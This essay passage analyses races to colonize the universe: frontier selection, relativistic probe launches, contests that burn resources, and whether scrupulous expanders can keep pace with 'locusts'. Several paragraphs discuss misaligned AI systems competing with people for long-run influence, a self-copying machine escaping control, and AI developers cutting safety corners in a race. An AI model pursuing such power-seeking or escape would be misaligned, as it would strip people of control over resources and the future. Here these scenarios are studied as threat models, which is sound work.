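The leading-edge condition describes only the colonists at the frontier, who eventually occupy a very small part of the settled volume. In a settled sphere 10,000 light-years in radius, 27 percent of the volume lies within 1,000 light-years of the edge, but at a radius of a million light-years, only 0.3 percent does. Who ends up with most of the universe therefore depends on who stays in the places the frontier has passed.

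If every colonist moves on, the oases behind the frontier stay empty, at least for a while. This is close to what happens in Hanson's 1998 paper, where descendants keep their ancestors' preferences and chase the colonization wave. In 2008 Hanson considered what would happen if a few colonists stayed behind at a small number of oases. Once these were well developed, the colonists could send seeds to the deserted oases nearby and would soon fill the region. Since invasion isn't worthwhile, they could then hold it indefinitely.

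A lineage's final share of a region would therefore depend on how much of the edge it held when the wave passed and how often it left settlers behind. If one lineage holds 90 percent of the edge but leaves settlers at one oasis in a hundred, while another holds 10 percent and leaves settlers everywhere it stops, the second would end up with about 92 percent of the region.

Leaving settlers behind slows a lineage, but possibly very little. In the earlier example, suppose a colony holds back 1 percent of its resources for those who stay. Those resources could have made 10,000 seeds, so the settlers get a good start. But the length of a hop depends on the logarithm of the number of seeds, so it shrinks by less than a tenth of a percent, and the lineage advances only about 0.03 percent more slowly. After 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, it would be about 31 light-years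 behind, or about one and a half hops. Selection would eventually remove it from the frontier, but it might settle much of the galaxy first.

Hanson agrees that competition for the edge selects against settlers only weakly. He adds that any settlers would exist in spite of that selection, so their behavior could be almost arbitrary. It might depend on a detail of how their ancestors encoded their aims, much as the few microbes at the edge of a colony can spread traits unrelated to speed. Fast colonists could leave behind settlers who build lasting civilizations or who do nothing of value.

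Not all ancestral aims would survive the trip, though. In a 2000 message, Hanson noted that the frontier is a simple environment, mostly dead matter at varying densities. Large seeds can carry plenty of information that is useless for the race, but if seeds are small, selection may remove burdensome extras such as, in his example, "a memory of human desires". The settlers' values may then depend on how hard it is to carry a little more data.

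Slower colonists could also take what the leaders leave. Hanson thought in 2000 that most of the eventual settlers would come in later waves from the original source, rather than from leaders who changed their minds. A second wave at 79 percent of the leading speed would cover about half as much volume as the first at any given time, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. It could grow on resources that took too long to use to interest the leaders, and it would not have to fight anyone for the places they had abandoned. The 1998 paper mentions such waves but doesn't model them, and Hanson calls this perhaps its most serious omission.

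Even if no civilization abandons territory, the fastest-expanding one may take a long time to have the most territory in full use. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) compares a strategy that spreads at 50 percent of light speed and takes 10 million years to make full use of new territory with one that spreads at 52 percent but takes 100 million years. The slower spreader has more territory in full use early on, but the faster one later overtakes it. If the two started together in a universe that was not expanding, they would have equal amounts in full use after about 2.35 billion years.

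*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* extends Hanson's reasoning from the frontier to whole civilizations. It argues that unless values become fixed early, selection will favor agents that are better at surviving, multiplying and expanding, and that those with the "grabbiest" values will control the most resources, other things being equal. But the colonists who win Hanson's race move fast and abandon nearly everything they reach, so they are not especially grabby in this sense. A grabbier lineage would give up a little speed to leave settlers at every oasis, and under defense dominance it would keep those oases.

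## How much a race for the stars would consume

Hanson never estimates what share of the cosmic commons, his name for the unowned resources of space, a race would consume. The title of his paper suggests most of it, but the share could be tiny. A colony that used all its star's light for 250 years before launching, the longest wait in the earlier example, would consume about one forty-millionth of what a star like the Sun emits in ten billion years. To consume much more, colonists would need a faster way to use up matter and a reason to keep consuming it.

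A rival gives expanders a reason to use more resources only if doing so wins more territory. In that case, an expander that saves resources for later will lose ground to one that doesn't. Otherwise, saving is no disadvantage, and the race doesn't tend to eliminate expanders that save.

### What extra speed costs

To reach speed v, a probe of mass m needs kinetic energy of

(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

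Here c is the speed of light, and mc² is the energy contained in the probe's mass. As v approaches c, the energy grows without limit, while the time that going faster could still save shrinks toward zero. The table shows both for a trip of a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

| Speed | Kinetic energy | Arrives behind a light signal by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 mc² | 111 million years |
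| 0.99c | 6.1 mc² | 10.1 million years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 mc² | 1.0 million years |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 mc² | 0.1 million years |

Traveling at 0.999c instead of 0.99c takes three and a half times the energy and saves about 9 million years. That time would matter little to a settler without rivals, because many of the stars at the destination will shine for billions of years. But 9 million years is plenty of time to settle a galaxy 100,000 light-years across and prepare its defenses, so a small difference in speed could decide who gets every galaxy that two expanders both want. In the model in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, high-speed strategies tend to dominate the universe even if they appear much less often than slow ones.

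Speed also affects how far a probe can ever get. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away and slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculated that a probe launched at 0.5c could eventually reach galaxies that are now 4 billion light-years away, and one launched at 0.99c could reach 13.3 billion. By the same equations, launching at 0.999c would increase the distance by another 11 percent, and so the number of reachable galaxies by about 36 percent.

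Most of that gain disappears if probes can stop to regain speed. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) reports that a stop every billion years would let a probe at 0.5c travel 86 percent farther, which multiplies the volume it can reach by more than six. Probes that regained speed often enough would travel less than 1 percent farther at 0.999c than at 0.99c, so the extra speed would matter almost entirely because of rivals.

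### Launching from one star

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to show how easily one civilization could settle the reachable universe. In their plan, machines take the planet Mercury apart and turn half of it into solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power further digging, so the work speeds up and finishes in about 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers then fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket for braking and a 30-gram machine that can copy itself.

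With fusion rockets, the launchers would send two 15-ton probes at 0.8c to each of 762 million galaxies, using all the power from the collectors for six hours. With antimatter rockets, they would send forty 5-kilogram probes at 0.99c to each of 4.1 billion galaxies, which would take a little over two hours. If the copying machine weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years, still a short time compared with the journey.

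A civilization in a race would want to go faster, which takes more resources for two reasons. A rocket that has to stop from a higher speed must carry more fuel. Smaller dust grains can also destroy a probe at higher speeds, and the number of probes needed for one to survive rises exponentially with the number of dangerous grains along the way. The next table extends Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter design to higher speeds, using their dust model and the same 4.1 billion targets. Its first row is lower than their estimate because they rounded up the mass and number of the probes.

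| Speed | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99c | 3.2 kg | 31 | about an hour |
| 0.999c | 24 kg | 17,000 | 1.7 years |
| 0.9999c | 186 kg | 200 billion | 540 million years |

At 0.99999c, the launch would take more energy than the whole Milky Way contains. The table pessimistically assumes that no probe has a shield and that every probe has to cross the greatest distance. Sandberg describes the limit from dust as almost binary, with modest energy needs below some speed and enormous ones above it. He assumes that heavier probes can survive larger grains, which would move this limit to higher speeds. But thin gas also heats a fast probe. He finds that in interstellar space, a cube one meter across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, and a narrow cylinder of the same length at about 0.99995c.

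A barrier like this protects most of the commons. Racers will use more energy to go faster until they get close to it, but below it even the fastest launch uses a small part of what one star can supply. The barrier is weaker if they can convert matter directly into energy. The launch at 0.9999c would then take about four Earth masses of matter instead of 540 million years of sunlight, and a civilization with a few spare planets might be willing to use them in exchange for 4 billion galaxies.

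### How many times the race starts again

In Hanson's model, colonists become rapacious over thousands of short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that short hops are unnecessary. Apart from the risk of collisions, a far galaxy is as easy to reach as a near one, because the probe only has to coast for longer between launch and braking. Once it lands, it can send copies to nearly every star in that galaxy, so two or three generations are enough for the entire reachable universe. With so few generations, selection has little chance to favor rapacious colonists. The colonies also have little to race for, because other probes are already on their way to everything else.

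How much a race wastes depends on how much territory expanders gain for each place they use up. Direct launches waste little even if they use up the whole home system, because one solar system is a negligible part of 4 billion galaxies. But in Hanson's model, each colony at the edge founds only one more on average, so if every colony used up its oasis to reach the next, the expansion would consume every oasis along the frontier's path.

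Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and the efficiency of the braking rockets as the weakest parts of their design. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, getting beyond our local group of galaxies would be difficult. Even on their assumptions, the Milky Way may be too dusty for launches from the Sun, so the probes might first have to set up bases roughly ten thousand light-years outside it. Hanson's frontier would return if probes could cross only short gaps, but needing a few such bases would not be enough to bring it back.

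A forum post, *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization*, raises another objection to the plan. A single probe that lands in a galaxy still has to spread through it. Even with a lead of 20,000 years, it could claim only the stars within 20,000 light-years of its landing point before a rival fleet arrived everywhere at once. In the post's scenario, the fleet gathers matter and copies itself without stopping. To do this, it has to accelerate some of the matter it meets to its own speed and throw the rest backward. A faster fleet needs more matter for the same amount of usable energy, so the post predicts that the race would burn much of the reachable universe as rocket fuel.

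One reader replied that catching matter on the way would slow the fleet down, and that a straight path at 0.99c can beat one with a series of stops at 0.999c. The faster fleet loses its advantage if its route is more than 0.9 percent longer, which happens if it zigzags about 8 degrees from the direct line. The post's author conceded that probes might do better to stop completely, but only rarely.

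A rival may not need to gather resources along the way, though. By Sandberg's figures, a civilization that converted one solar system's mass into probes and energy could send more than 5,000 tons of probes at about 0.96c to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. The probes would reach all of a galaxy's stars at about the same time.

Settlers who have a galaxy to themselves can spread through it using very little energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives 12.5 gigawatt-hours as the energy needed to send one probe at 0.01c, which sunlight delivers to a square kilometer near Earth in about nine hours. But at that speed the settlers would need 10 million years to cross the Milky Way, and a faster rival could take most of it in the meantime.

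A race is most likely to consume a lot of resources if expanders cannot compete over very long distances and can convert stars into energy quickly, perhaps by feeding them to small black holes. Suppose that beyond about 140 million light-years, ten times the usual spacing between bright galaxies, a direct launch loses to one from a closer base. Each newly settled galaxy would then have thousands of others in range, many still unclaimed, and its owners would have reason to use its resources to reach them first.

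How much energy settlers could use in a race depends on how long they can stop to collect it. Over 140 million light-years, traveling at 0.999c instead of 0.99c saves about 1.3 million years, so a longer stop to collect the extra energy would make them arrive later. In 1.3 million years, a star like the Sun gives off about a hundredth of one percent of its lifetime's light. Settlers who live on starlight would therefore have to move on with nearly all of the stars' fuel unburned. If they could convert whole stars to energy in a few centuries, they could use up the galaxy and still arrive sooner than they would at 0.99c.

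### Two groups in the same race

Armstrong and Sandberg did not optimize their plan for speed. Five years later, Sandberg studied how to do so for groups with mature technology that can turn mass into energy with perfect efficiency. He assumes that nobody can take what others have claimed, because defenders could destroy their own resources before an invader got them, leaving the invader with a loss.

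If a group makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest to power them, then

γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²).

Using half the mass as fuel gives a speed of 0.87c, using 90 percent gives 0.995c, and using 99 percent gives 0.99995c. If two groups launch the same probes at the same targets, their probes' Lorentz factors (γ) are proportional to the groups' resources. Sandberg concludes that the richer group can beat the poorer one everywhere. If the poorer group flies at 0.995c, a rival with only 1 percent more resources reaches a target a billion light-years away about 100,000 years earlier.

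The poorer group can respond by sending fewer, faster probes to its favorite targets. A richer group that sees this can do the same and still win, though it may have to leave some other targets for later. The poorer group's best hope is therefore to hide where it is aiming or when it launches.

Leaving early is less useful than in Barzel's race for a single prize. A probe that leaves d years later but flies faster still arrives first over a distance L if

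d < L(1/v_1 − 1/v_2),

where v_1 is the earlier probe's speed and v_2 the later one's. Over a billion light-years, an improvement of one billionth of the speed of light is worth a year's delay. Sandberg therefore expects rational groups to keep improving their technology for a long time before they launch, unless a weaker group tries to slip away first.

Gathering resources nearby can also be worth the delay. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The other group can reach only 0.55c at first and would need 361 years if it left immediately. If it first settles nearby stars and then uses their resources for one fast trip, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering. The first group could have prevented this by claiming those nearby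 stars itself, so the race favors groups that seize nearby resources as well as groups that travel fast.

Very high speeds do not require very large territories. The energy a launch needs is proportional to γ − 1, while the resources within a given radius grow with the cube of that radius. A single solar system can supply the energy for a γ of 2, and reaching a γ of 100 million would take a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for a γ of 2. Sandberg therefore expects the race for speed to use up only a very small part of what the racers can reach.

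He allows two exceptions. Dust could be so bad that a racer has to launch huge numbers of probes for one to arrive. Or rivals could already be flying at the highest possible speed. In that case, he compares additional probes to lottery tickets, because each gives its owner another chance that the other side's probes will fail or arrive late. A racer can keep launching them until it runs out of matter.

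### A contest for one galaxy

A simple contest shows how much matter the lottery could burn. Two players, A and B, each own half of a galaxy. They compete for a second galaxy of the same size by spending part of what they own. If A spends c_A and B spends c_B, A ends up with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B).

The first part is what A has left, and the second is A's share of the new galaxy. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. It fits the lottery well because, if all the probes are alike and chance determines which arrives first, A's chance of winning any star equals A's share of the probes.

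A should keep spending until another unit wins exactly one unit of territory, which happens when

c_B/(c_A + c_B)² = 1.

B faces the same problem, so both players spend the same amount, 0.25, which is half of what each originally held. Each gets half of the new galaxy and ends up with 0.75. If they had split the new galaxy without racing, each would have had 1.0. This is rent dissipation again, though together the players waste only half of the prize's value instead of all of it.

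A and B can't avoid this by each choosing separately to spend less. If both spent only 0.01, A could raise its spending to 0.09, win nine tenths of the new galaxy and end up with 1.31, while B would get 0.59. Only an agreement that both could trust would save each of them the other 0.25.

The result depends above all on the assumption that a player's share responds smoothly to spending. Suppose the odds of A winning are (c_A/c_B)^s. In the original contest s is 1, so doubling your spending doubles your odds. For values of s up to 2, each player spends s/4.

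| Effect of doubling your spending | Each player spends | Each ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Odds rise by 7% (s = 0.1) | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| Odds double (s = 1) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Odds quadruple (s = 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Below the speed limit, Sandberg's race is even more sensitive than the last row, since a slightly richer group wins everything. Equal rivals would be willing to use all their resources for speed, but they would hit the limit before they had used much. At the limit, their probes are equally fast, so the outcome depends on how reliable the probes are. If nearly every probe arrives on schedule, the first to launch or the closest to the target wins, extra probes achieve almost nothing, and s is close to zero. If chance has a large effect on arrival times, s is close to 1 and the lottery can consume a lot of resources.

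The contest also assumes that there are only two players, that the prize is as large as their holdings, and that they can spend those holdings before the race is over. Two groups racing from one solar system for a whole galaxy would be willing to burn the entire system, but that is only one of the galaxy's 250 billion stars, using Newman and Sagan's figure. The loss becomes large only if groups burn each galaxy they hold in a race for about one more. That might happen if they expand in short hops, but not if they launch directly to billions of galaxies.

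More players make the waste worse. Ten players who each owned a tenth of the first galaxy would each spend 0.09 of a galaxy. Together they would burn 90 percent of the first galaxy, and each would win a tenth of the second. There may well be many players, because launches that take few resources attract groups with very different aims. Armstrong and Sandberg expect some to want the room and others to be fleeing a dominant group. Some might have no use for the universe but claim it to keep others from having it.

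The players so far all count what they burn as a loss. A locust that cares only about gaining new territory does not. Suppose B is such a locust and burns its entire 0.5 of the first galaxy. A's best reply is to burn about 0.21, which leaves it with 0.29 of the first galaxy and wins it 0.29 of the second. The locust keeps none of the first galaxy but takes 0.71 of the second, so it finishes ahead of A, 0.71 to 0.59. If B also counted what it burned as a loss, B would finish with about 0.04 more and A with about 0.16 more.

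## Whether other goals and scruples slow an expander down

The fifth premise is that other goals and scruples slow an expander down. If that is wrong, a race for empty territory would still favor fast expanders, but they could have almost any goals. The researcher Carl Shulman argued for this possibility in a 2012 thought experiment that later writers often discuss.

### Expanding first and choosing later

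Shulman imagined two neighboring civilizations that begin to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as quickly as possible. The Locusts gain little speed from their narrower goal, because the Eudaimonians can postpone theirs. They can expand at nearly top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and then use the resources they hold to create happy lives.

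Shulman gave four reasons to expect the Eudaimonians to keep up. One is that goals take up very little storage. A probe that can cross space, copy itself and launch the copies needs perhaps many exabytes of engineering and astronomical data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions for what to do after the race might add a billionth to that. Data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days' travel. Collisions and uneven distances between stars would make far more difference. The probes could also carry just an instruction to obey later messages from home.

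The second reason is that space is expanding, so probes can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In an infinite universe without that limit, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the outcome, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones.

Third, machines can copy their goals much more accurately than living things copy their genes, by storing several copies of their instructions and comparing them. If each bit in a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three independent copies will get that bit wrong about three times in a trillion. Eudaimonians would therefore be unlikely to turn into Locusts through copying errors.

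Shulman's last reason concerns waste. Locusts stuck behind the frontier might take apart whole solar systems for a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up. Eudaimonians would also burn some resources when that made them noticeably faster, because the extra territory would be worth more than what they burned. But as unclaimed space runs out, burning the same amount gains less territory. Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last places they reached, and could cut back well before then.

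Hanson agreed, in a comment on Shulman's argument, that patient colonists could end up with a large share of the resources the race left unused. They would have to control much of the frontier at the start, compete as hard as everyone else, and turn to other uses only in places too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control." Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human being who has it. That is a fair answer if the builders know how to give a machine goals that last for billions of years. If they don't, the Eudaimonians' plan fails however fast their probes are.

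### Stealing a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses the general form of Shulman's idea, the assumption that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use to gain resources, and so need not fall behind in competition over the long-run future. The name comes from the mathematics of games. In tic-tac-toe, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

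Christiano had in mind competition between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. Suppose such systems control 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. If people form 99 groups, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry people should end up with 99 percent of the influence. The strategies people copy have to gain them "flexible" influence, which they can decide later how to use, because they don't yet know what they will want.

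Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from. He lists eleven ways it could fail, several of which apply to expansion. A reckless agent can take risks with the whole world that a careful one would refuse. People are easier to threaten than machines because they have living bodies. People also want many things besides long-run influence. If AI systems put all their resources into gaining influence while people put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems could end up with almost a tenth of the influence instead of a hundredth.

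Christiano calls this last problem a one-time advantage for the AI systems that leaves the rest of the argument intact. Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. A compounding advantage would be much worse. Suppose that people and the AI systems together expand ten-billionfold into the same space, and that people's other spending halves their growth rate. By the formula for two types that share a territory, people's share would fall from 99 percent to about a hundredth of one percent. The Eudaimonians avoid this only by putting off nearly all their spending until the end.

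### What locusts will burn

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith argued that locusts may break the strategy-stealing assumption. A utilitarian can copy a paperclip maximizer because both want to have resources left at the end, but a locust does not want this. It would burn the galaxy it was in to reach the next one 1 percent faster, while the other two would hesitate.

Bargaining with a locust doesn't help either, because it likes burning galaxies. By contrast, two paperclip maximizers that were burning galaxies to outrun each other would both gain from an agreement to stop. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes races that every participant would like to end from conflicts in which one side would gain nothing by stopping.

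Shulman and Carlsmith may both be right, depending on how much new territory can be reached from each place. Suppose an expander that burns a galaxy wins three new ones, while one that preserves it wins only two and a half on average but keeps the old one. In the last round of expansion, a Eudaimonian should preserve its galaxy, since this leaves it with 3.5 galaxies instead of 3. With two rounds to go, however, burning gives it three galaxies that will each become 3.5, for a total of 10.5, while preserving gives it 1 + 2.5 × 3.5, or 9.75. It should therefore burn its galaxy, and the case for burning is even stronger in earlier rounds. The Eudaimonian would behave exactly like a locust until the last round, and would burn about an eighth of all the galaxies it reached.

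Now suppose that a burned galaxy leads to only one new galaxy, as at the leading edge in Hanson's model, and a preserved galaxy leads to 0.9 on average. Burning a galaxy then gains the Eudaimonian a tenth of a galaxy at the frontier. However many rounds remain, a frontier galaxy leads to fewer than ten preserved galaxies in total, so a tenth of one is worth less than the galaxy burned to gain it. The Eudaimonian therefore never burns anything, and after 20 rounds it holds only 12 percent as much of the frontier as a locust lineage that started level with it. Under defense dominance it can keep everything it preserved, but locusts will reach and burn most of what lies ahead.

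Locusts thus have the greatest advantage when expansion proceeds by short hops that each lead to little new territory. Their advantage is much smaller when probes can fly directly to billions of galaxies, because even the fastest practical launch may need only a small part of one star's output, so locusts would burn little that other expanders would not. Carlsmith says he is not an expert on the physics that determines which case is realistic.

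One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favors defense in most respects at about 80 percent, and concluded that letting locusts spread unchecked might lose about 20 percent of the future's value. This estimate depends on defense dominance being enough to contain locusts, but defense dominance protects only the places that others already hold. If locusts are also faster, they could take most of the unclaimed universe without attacking anyone, and the loss would be much larger than 20 percent. The estimate is more reasonable if they are no faster. The reader also conceded that the most efficient large structures in space might be too slow to dodge attacks, so owners might have to choose between efficiency and safety.

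### Where locusts would come from

Carlsmith admits that his locust example is a little unfair. He picks the values that would be hardest to compete with out of all possible values, and real competition may never produce them.

People could build locusts on purpose, but Shulman doubted that many would want to. The first launch might require a huge mobilization of resources, and supporters would more easily get excited about probes that will eventually create something valuable, send back knowledge or keep others out. But if launches became cheap enough for a small group to afford, a few people who admired growth for its own sake could send locusts themselves.

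Locusts could also develop gradually. Carlsmith describes a pressure on agents to want useful things for their own sake, because those that do may compete better. A coffee chain that opens shops to fund a hospital might keep promoting the managers who open the most shops, until nobody in charge cares about the hospital. Christiano similarly worries that if large organizations work better when they pursue simple measures of success, those that do may gain ground over those with subtler aims. Shulman's error-correcting copies would not prevent this kind of change, since it comes from decisions rather than copying mistakes.

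Someone at the talk pointed out that the first locusts would be only partly locusts. Carlsmith answered that the pressure toward wanting power for its own sake would apply to them too. Such a gradual change would give other agents some warning, but it would also make it hard to say when an ambitious competitor has become a locust.

Locusts might also arise by accident, for example if a self-copying mining machine escaped control and spread without any intelligent plan. Carlsmith expects simple replicators to do badly against intelligent rivals in the long run, because they would be slow to solve new problems, and he worries most about highly intelligent locusts. Aliens might also produce locusts, though he suspects that life is too rare for us to have neighbors within reach.

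The number of locusts matters less than where they start and whether they have a lasting speed advantage. A single lineage that is steadily faster can take over a frontier if the frontier moves far enough. But if the rest of the population expands too, a rare lineage with a small advantage may run out of room before it takes over. In the earlier example of logistic growth, a type that started at 1 percent of the population and grew 1 percent faster still made up only 1.3 percent after a ten-billionfold expansion.

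### Delays, drags and refusals

Some scruples make an expander start late, some slow it down throughout its expansion, and others keep it out of particular places. How much the expander loses depends mostly on which of these effects a scruple has.

A late start costs most while holdings are growing exponentially. If two expanders grow at the same rate r and one starts D years after the other, the early one will be ahead by a factor of

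e^(rD).

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, has estimated this factor for a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would power the machines that build more collectors. In Stone's model, the first mover's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. A rival who started four years late would therefore need $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. An 80-fold increase in four years means a doubling about every eight months, so a one-month delay would leave a latecomer about 9 percent smaller.

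If both groups kept growing at the same rate until they filled the solar system, the latecomer would end up with 1 part in 81, or 1.2 percent. One reader of Stone's analysis thought the machines might double every month, in which case a group that waited a year would fall behind by a factor of about 4,000. The reader added that this is why no group able to start would wait that long.

For an expander without rivals, the same delay hardly matters. Christiano notes that our decisions might move the start of colonization by decades, while the events that limit it take place over billions of years. Probes traveling close to the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now roughly 16 billion light-years away, and each year of delay reduces that distance by about one light-year. Waiting a thousand years would put about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

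Between these extremes is an expander with a rival some distance away. Suppose the two start x light-years apart and travel at the same speed v, in light-years per year, but one sets out D years late. If the expansion of the universe makes no difference, the late one will be first to a fraction

½(1 − vD/x)

of all distant places. The reason is that it has a head start of up to x light-years in the direction away from its rival, but none in directions to the side. At close to light speed, an expander whose rival starts 10 light-years away would get a quarter of the sky if it waited five years, and nothing outside its home if it waited ten. If the rival were a million light-years away, waiting a thousand years would reduce its share only from 50 percent to 49.95.

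Two groups that launch from the same solar system have no distance between them, so by this formula the later group would lose everything, however short its delay. But it could still arrive first by chance. Suppose each group sends one probe to a galaxy, and accidents along the way shift each arrival time by about 1,000 years either way (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). A group that leaves ten years late still has a 49.7 percent chance of arriving first. Its chance falls to 24 percent if it leaves 1,000 years late, and to below 2 percent if it leaves 3,000 years late. Sending many probes makes each side's first arrival more predictable, so a delay matters more.

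A steady drag has a different effect. If an expander is slower than its rival by a fraction ε, the rival eventually gets ahead of it in every direction and closes off the territory beyond. Even in the best direction, the slower one gets no farther than about

x/ε

light-years from home. The table gives this limit for a few cases, again ignoring the expansion of space.

| Distance between starting points | Slower by a trillionth | Slower by a millionth | Slower by 1 percent |
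|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | beyond the reachable universe | 10 million light-years | 1,000 light-years |
| 1 million light-years | beyond the reachable universe | beyond the reachable universe | 100 million light-years |

Shulman's argument about payloads holds up well here, because a slowdown of one part in a trillion would never confine the Eudaimonians. But it depends on the slowdown being tiny. If their scruples made them 1 percent slower, Eudaimonians who started 10 light-years from the Locusts could fill only a small part of the Milky Way.

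Over many hops, luck is less likely to offset a drag than a delay, because the drag adds up while good and bad luck partly cancel out. Suppose each hop takes 100 years, give or take 10, and one lineage is 1 percent slower. After 200 hops it will be about 200 years behind on average, which is as much as luck typically separates two such lineages. After that, the drag matters more than luck. In practice the drag would probably outweigh luck sooner, because each side's leaders on a wide frontier are the luckiest of its many colonies, so their luck would differ less.

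Finally, an expander that refuses to settle some places loses them but does not necessarily slow down. If it avoids one star system in a thousand, it loses a tenth of one percent of its territory, or more if it needed those systems as stepping stones. A broad enough refusal can slow expansion by lengthening the hops between settlements. When settlers refuse a fraction q of all oases, the average distance between the remaining ones grows by a factor of (1 − q)^(−1/3). Refusing a tenth of them makes hops about 4 percent longer, and refusing half makes them 26 percent longer.

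In a defense-dominant world, some of the most familiar scruples put an agent at almost no disadvantage. Carlsmith includes rules against lying, cheating and stealing among the possible handicaps of good agents. But an agent that refuses to seize other agents' territory gives up little if seizing it would not have been worthwhile.

### The price of particular scruples

Moral reflection usually delays settlement. Stone favors a long period of reflection before humanity spreads to the stars, because a bad start would be hard to correct once independent civilizations were scattered across the galaxy. Near home, where a few years can make a factor-of-80 difference, a group that stopped to reflect while others built would lose almost everything.

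But an expander can reflect and build at the same time. The Eudaimonians need to settle only the questions that affect the launch, and can send later instructions by radio or laser. Over a billion light-years, a light signal sent at launch would arrive about 10 million years before a probe traveling at 0.99c, so the people at home could debate for about that long and still get their instructions there before the probe arrives. Even on a trip of 10 light-years at a tenth of light speed, they would have 90 years.

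Launching first and deciding later works only for decisions about how to use territory. Those who doubt that anyone should settle space at all, or who fear that distant colonies will become cruel or dangerous, have to decide before launch. Their launch is delayed for as long as they reflect, and they might decide not to go. Probes that obey later messages would also need protection against forged ones.

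Testing a probe design for safety once before the first launch only delays the start, while testing every new generation may slow the whole expansion. Testing could also speed expansion up. If a careless expander's probes often fail, it has to launch more of them, which gives a careful expander an advantage. Rushing helps a careless expander mainly when its accidents harm others rather than itself.

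Armstrong, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom modeled a race of this second kind in 2013, in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution finishes first, and the chance that its AI is safe equals its level of caution. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

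Suppose everyone knows how skilled the teams are, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader's caution is s, the runner-up can win by lowering its own caution to just under s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, whereas if it let the leader win it would get (1 − e)s. It will therefore cut corners if s is greater than Δ/e, and the most caution the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e.

If the lead is 0.2 and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster (e is 1), the leader can set its caution no higher than 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e is 0.5, the chance falls to 60 percent. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when more teams take part or when teams know more about each other's skill.

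Defense dominance could either raise or lower e. It could lower e because a team that loses the race can still keep what it already holds. But if the winner claims everything else and can hold it permanently, losing becomes much worse, which would raise e. A rule that guaranteed the losers a share would reduce the incentive to cut corners.

An aversion to causing suffering may be a more serious handicap. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, by Jim Buhler, treats Shulman's argument as a reason to expect only weak selection among many values, but Buhler later argued that concern about suffering is an exception. He compared agents who value pleasure and don't mind suffering with agents who value pleasure but also want to prevent suffering. If creating ten units of value would cause x units of suffering, only the second group faces what Buhler calls a disvalue penalty, of x/10, which gives it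 a reason to be careful.

Buhler argues that the second group could not leave all of its concerns until later and act like the Eudaimonians in the meantime. The programs that control the probes might suffer. A conflict with another civilization could cause suffering on a huge scale, so the group would have to prepare before it met anyone. It would also have to guard against corruption of its own goals, since a civilization that tries to create happy minds and gets it slightly wrong might create miserable ones. People who worry most about suffering also tend to doubt that colonizing space is a good idea.

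Preparing for conflict would mostly delay an expander, while refusing to use control programs that suffer would keep slowing it down if those programs are better than the alternatives. One reader of Buhler's work compared technological progress to climbing a mountain. If many paths lead to the summit, a civilization can avoid those that involve suffering, but if the only path involves suffering, a civilization that refuses to take it falls behind permanently. Nobody knows which is true of programs that control probes. When another reader worried that every failed probe might experience something like starvation, Shulman answered that probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. That limits how much they could suffer, but doesn't tell us whether the best control programs would suffer at all.

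Buhler's case is strongest for agents who refuse to colonize, because they end up with no territory and cannot copy a rival's strategy without giving up their refusal. Selection would then remove the members of a civilization who are most worried about suffering, while leaving room for those who care about it but are willing to expand. Buhler is deeply uncertain how strong the overall effect is.

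An expander that respects existing life would mostly just decline to settle living worlds. If these are rare, it loses little territory and can still use lifeless planets or asteroids in the same systems. But leaving a living world alone may not save it, since a less scrupulous rival could settle there. If defense is dominant, the expander could prevent this with little effort by claiming the system, building on its lifeless bodies and keeping everyone else away from the living world.

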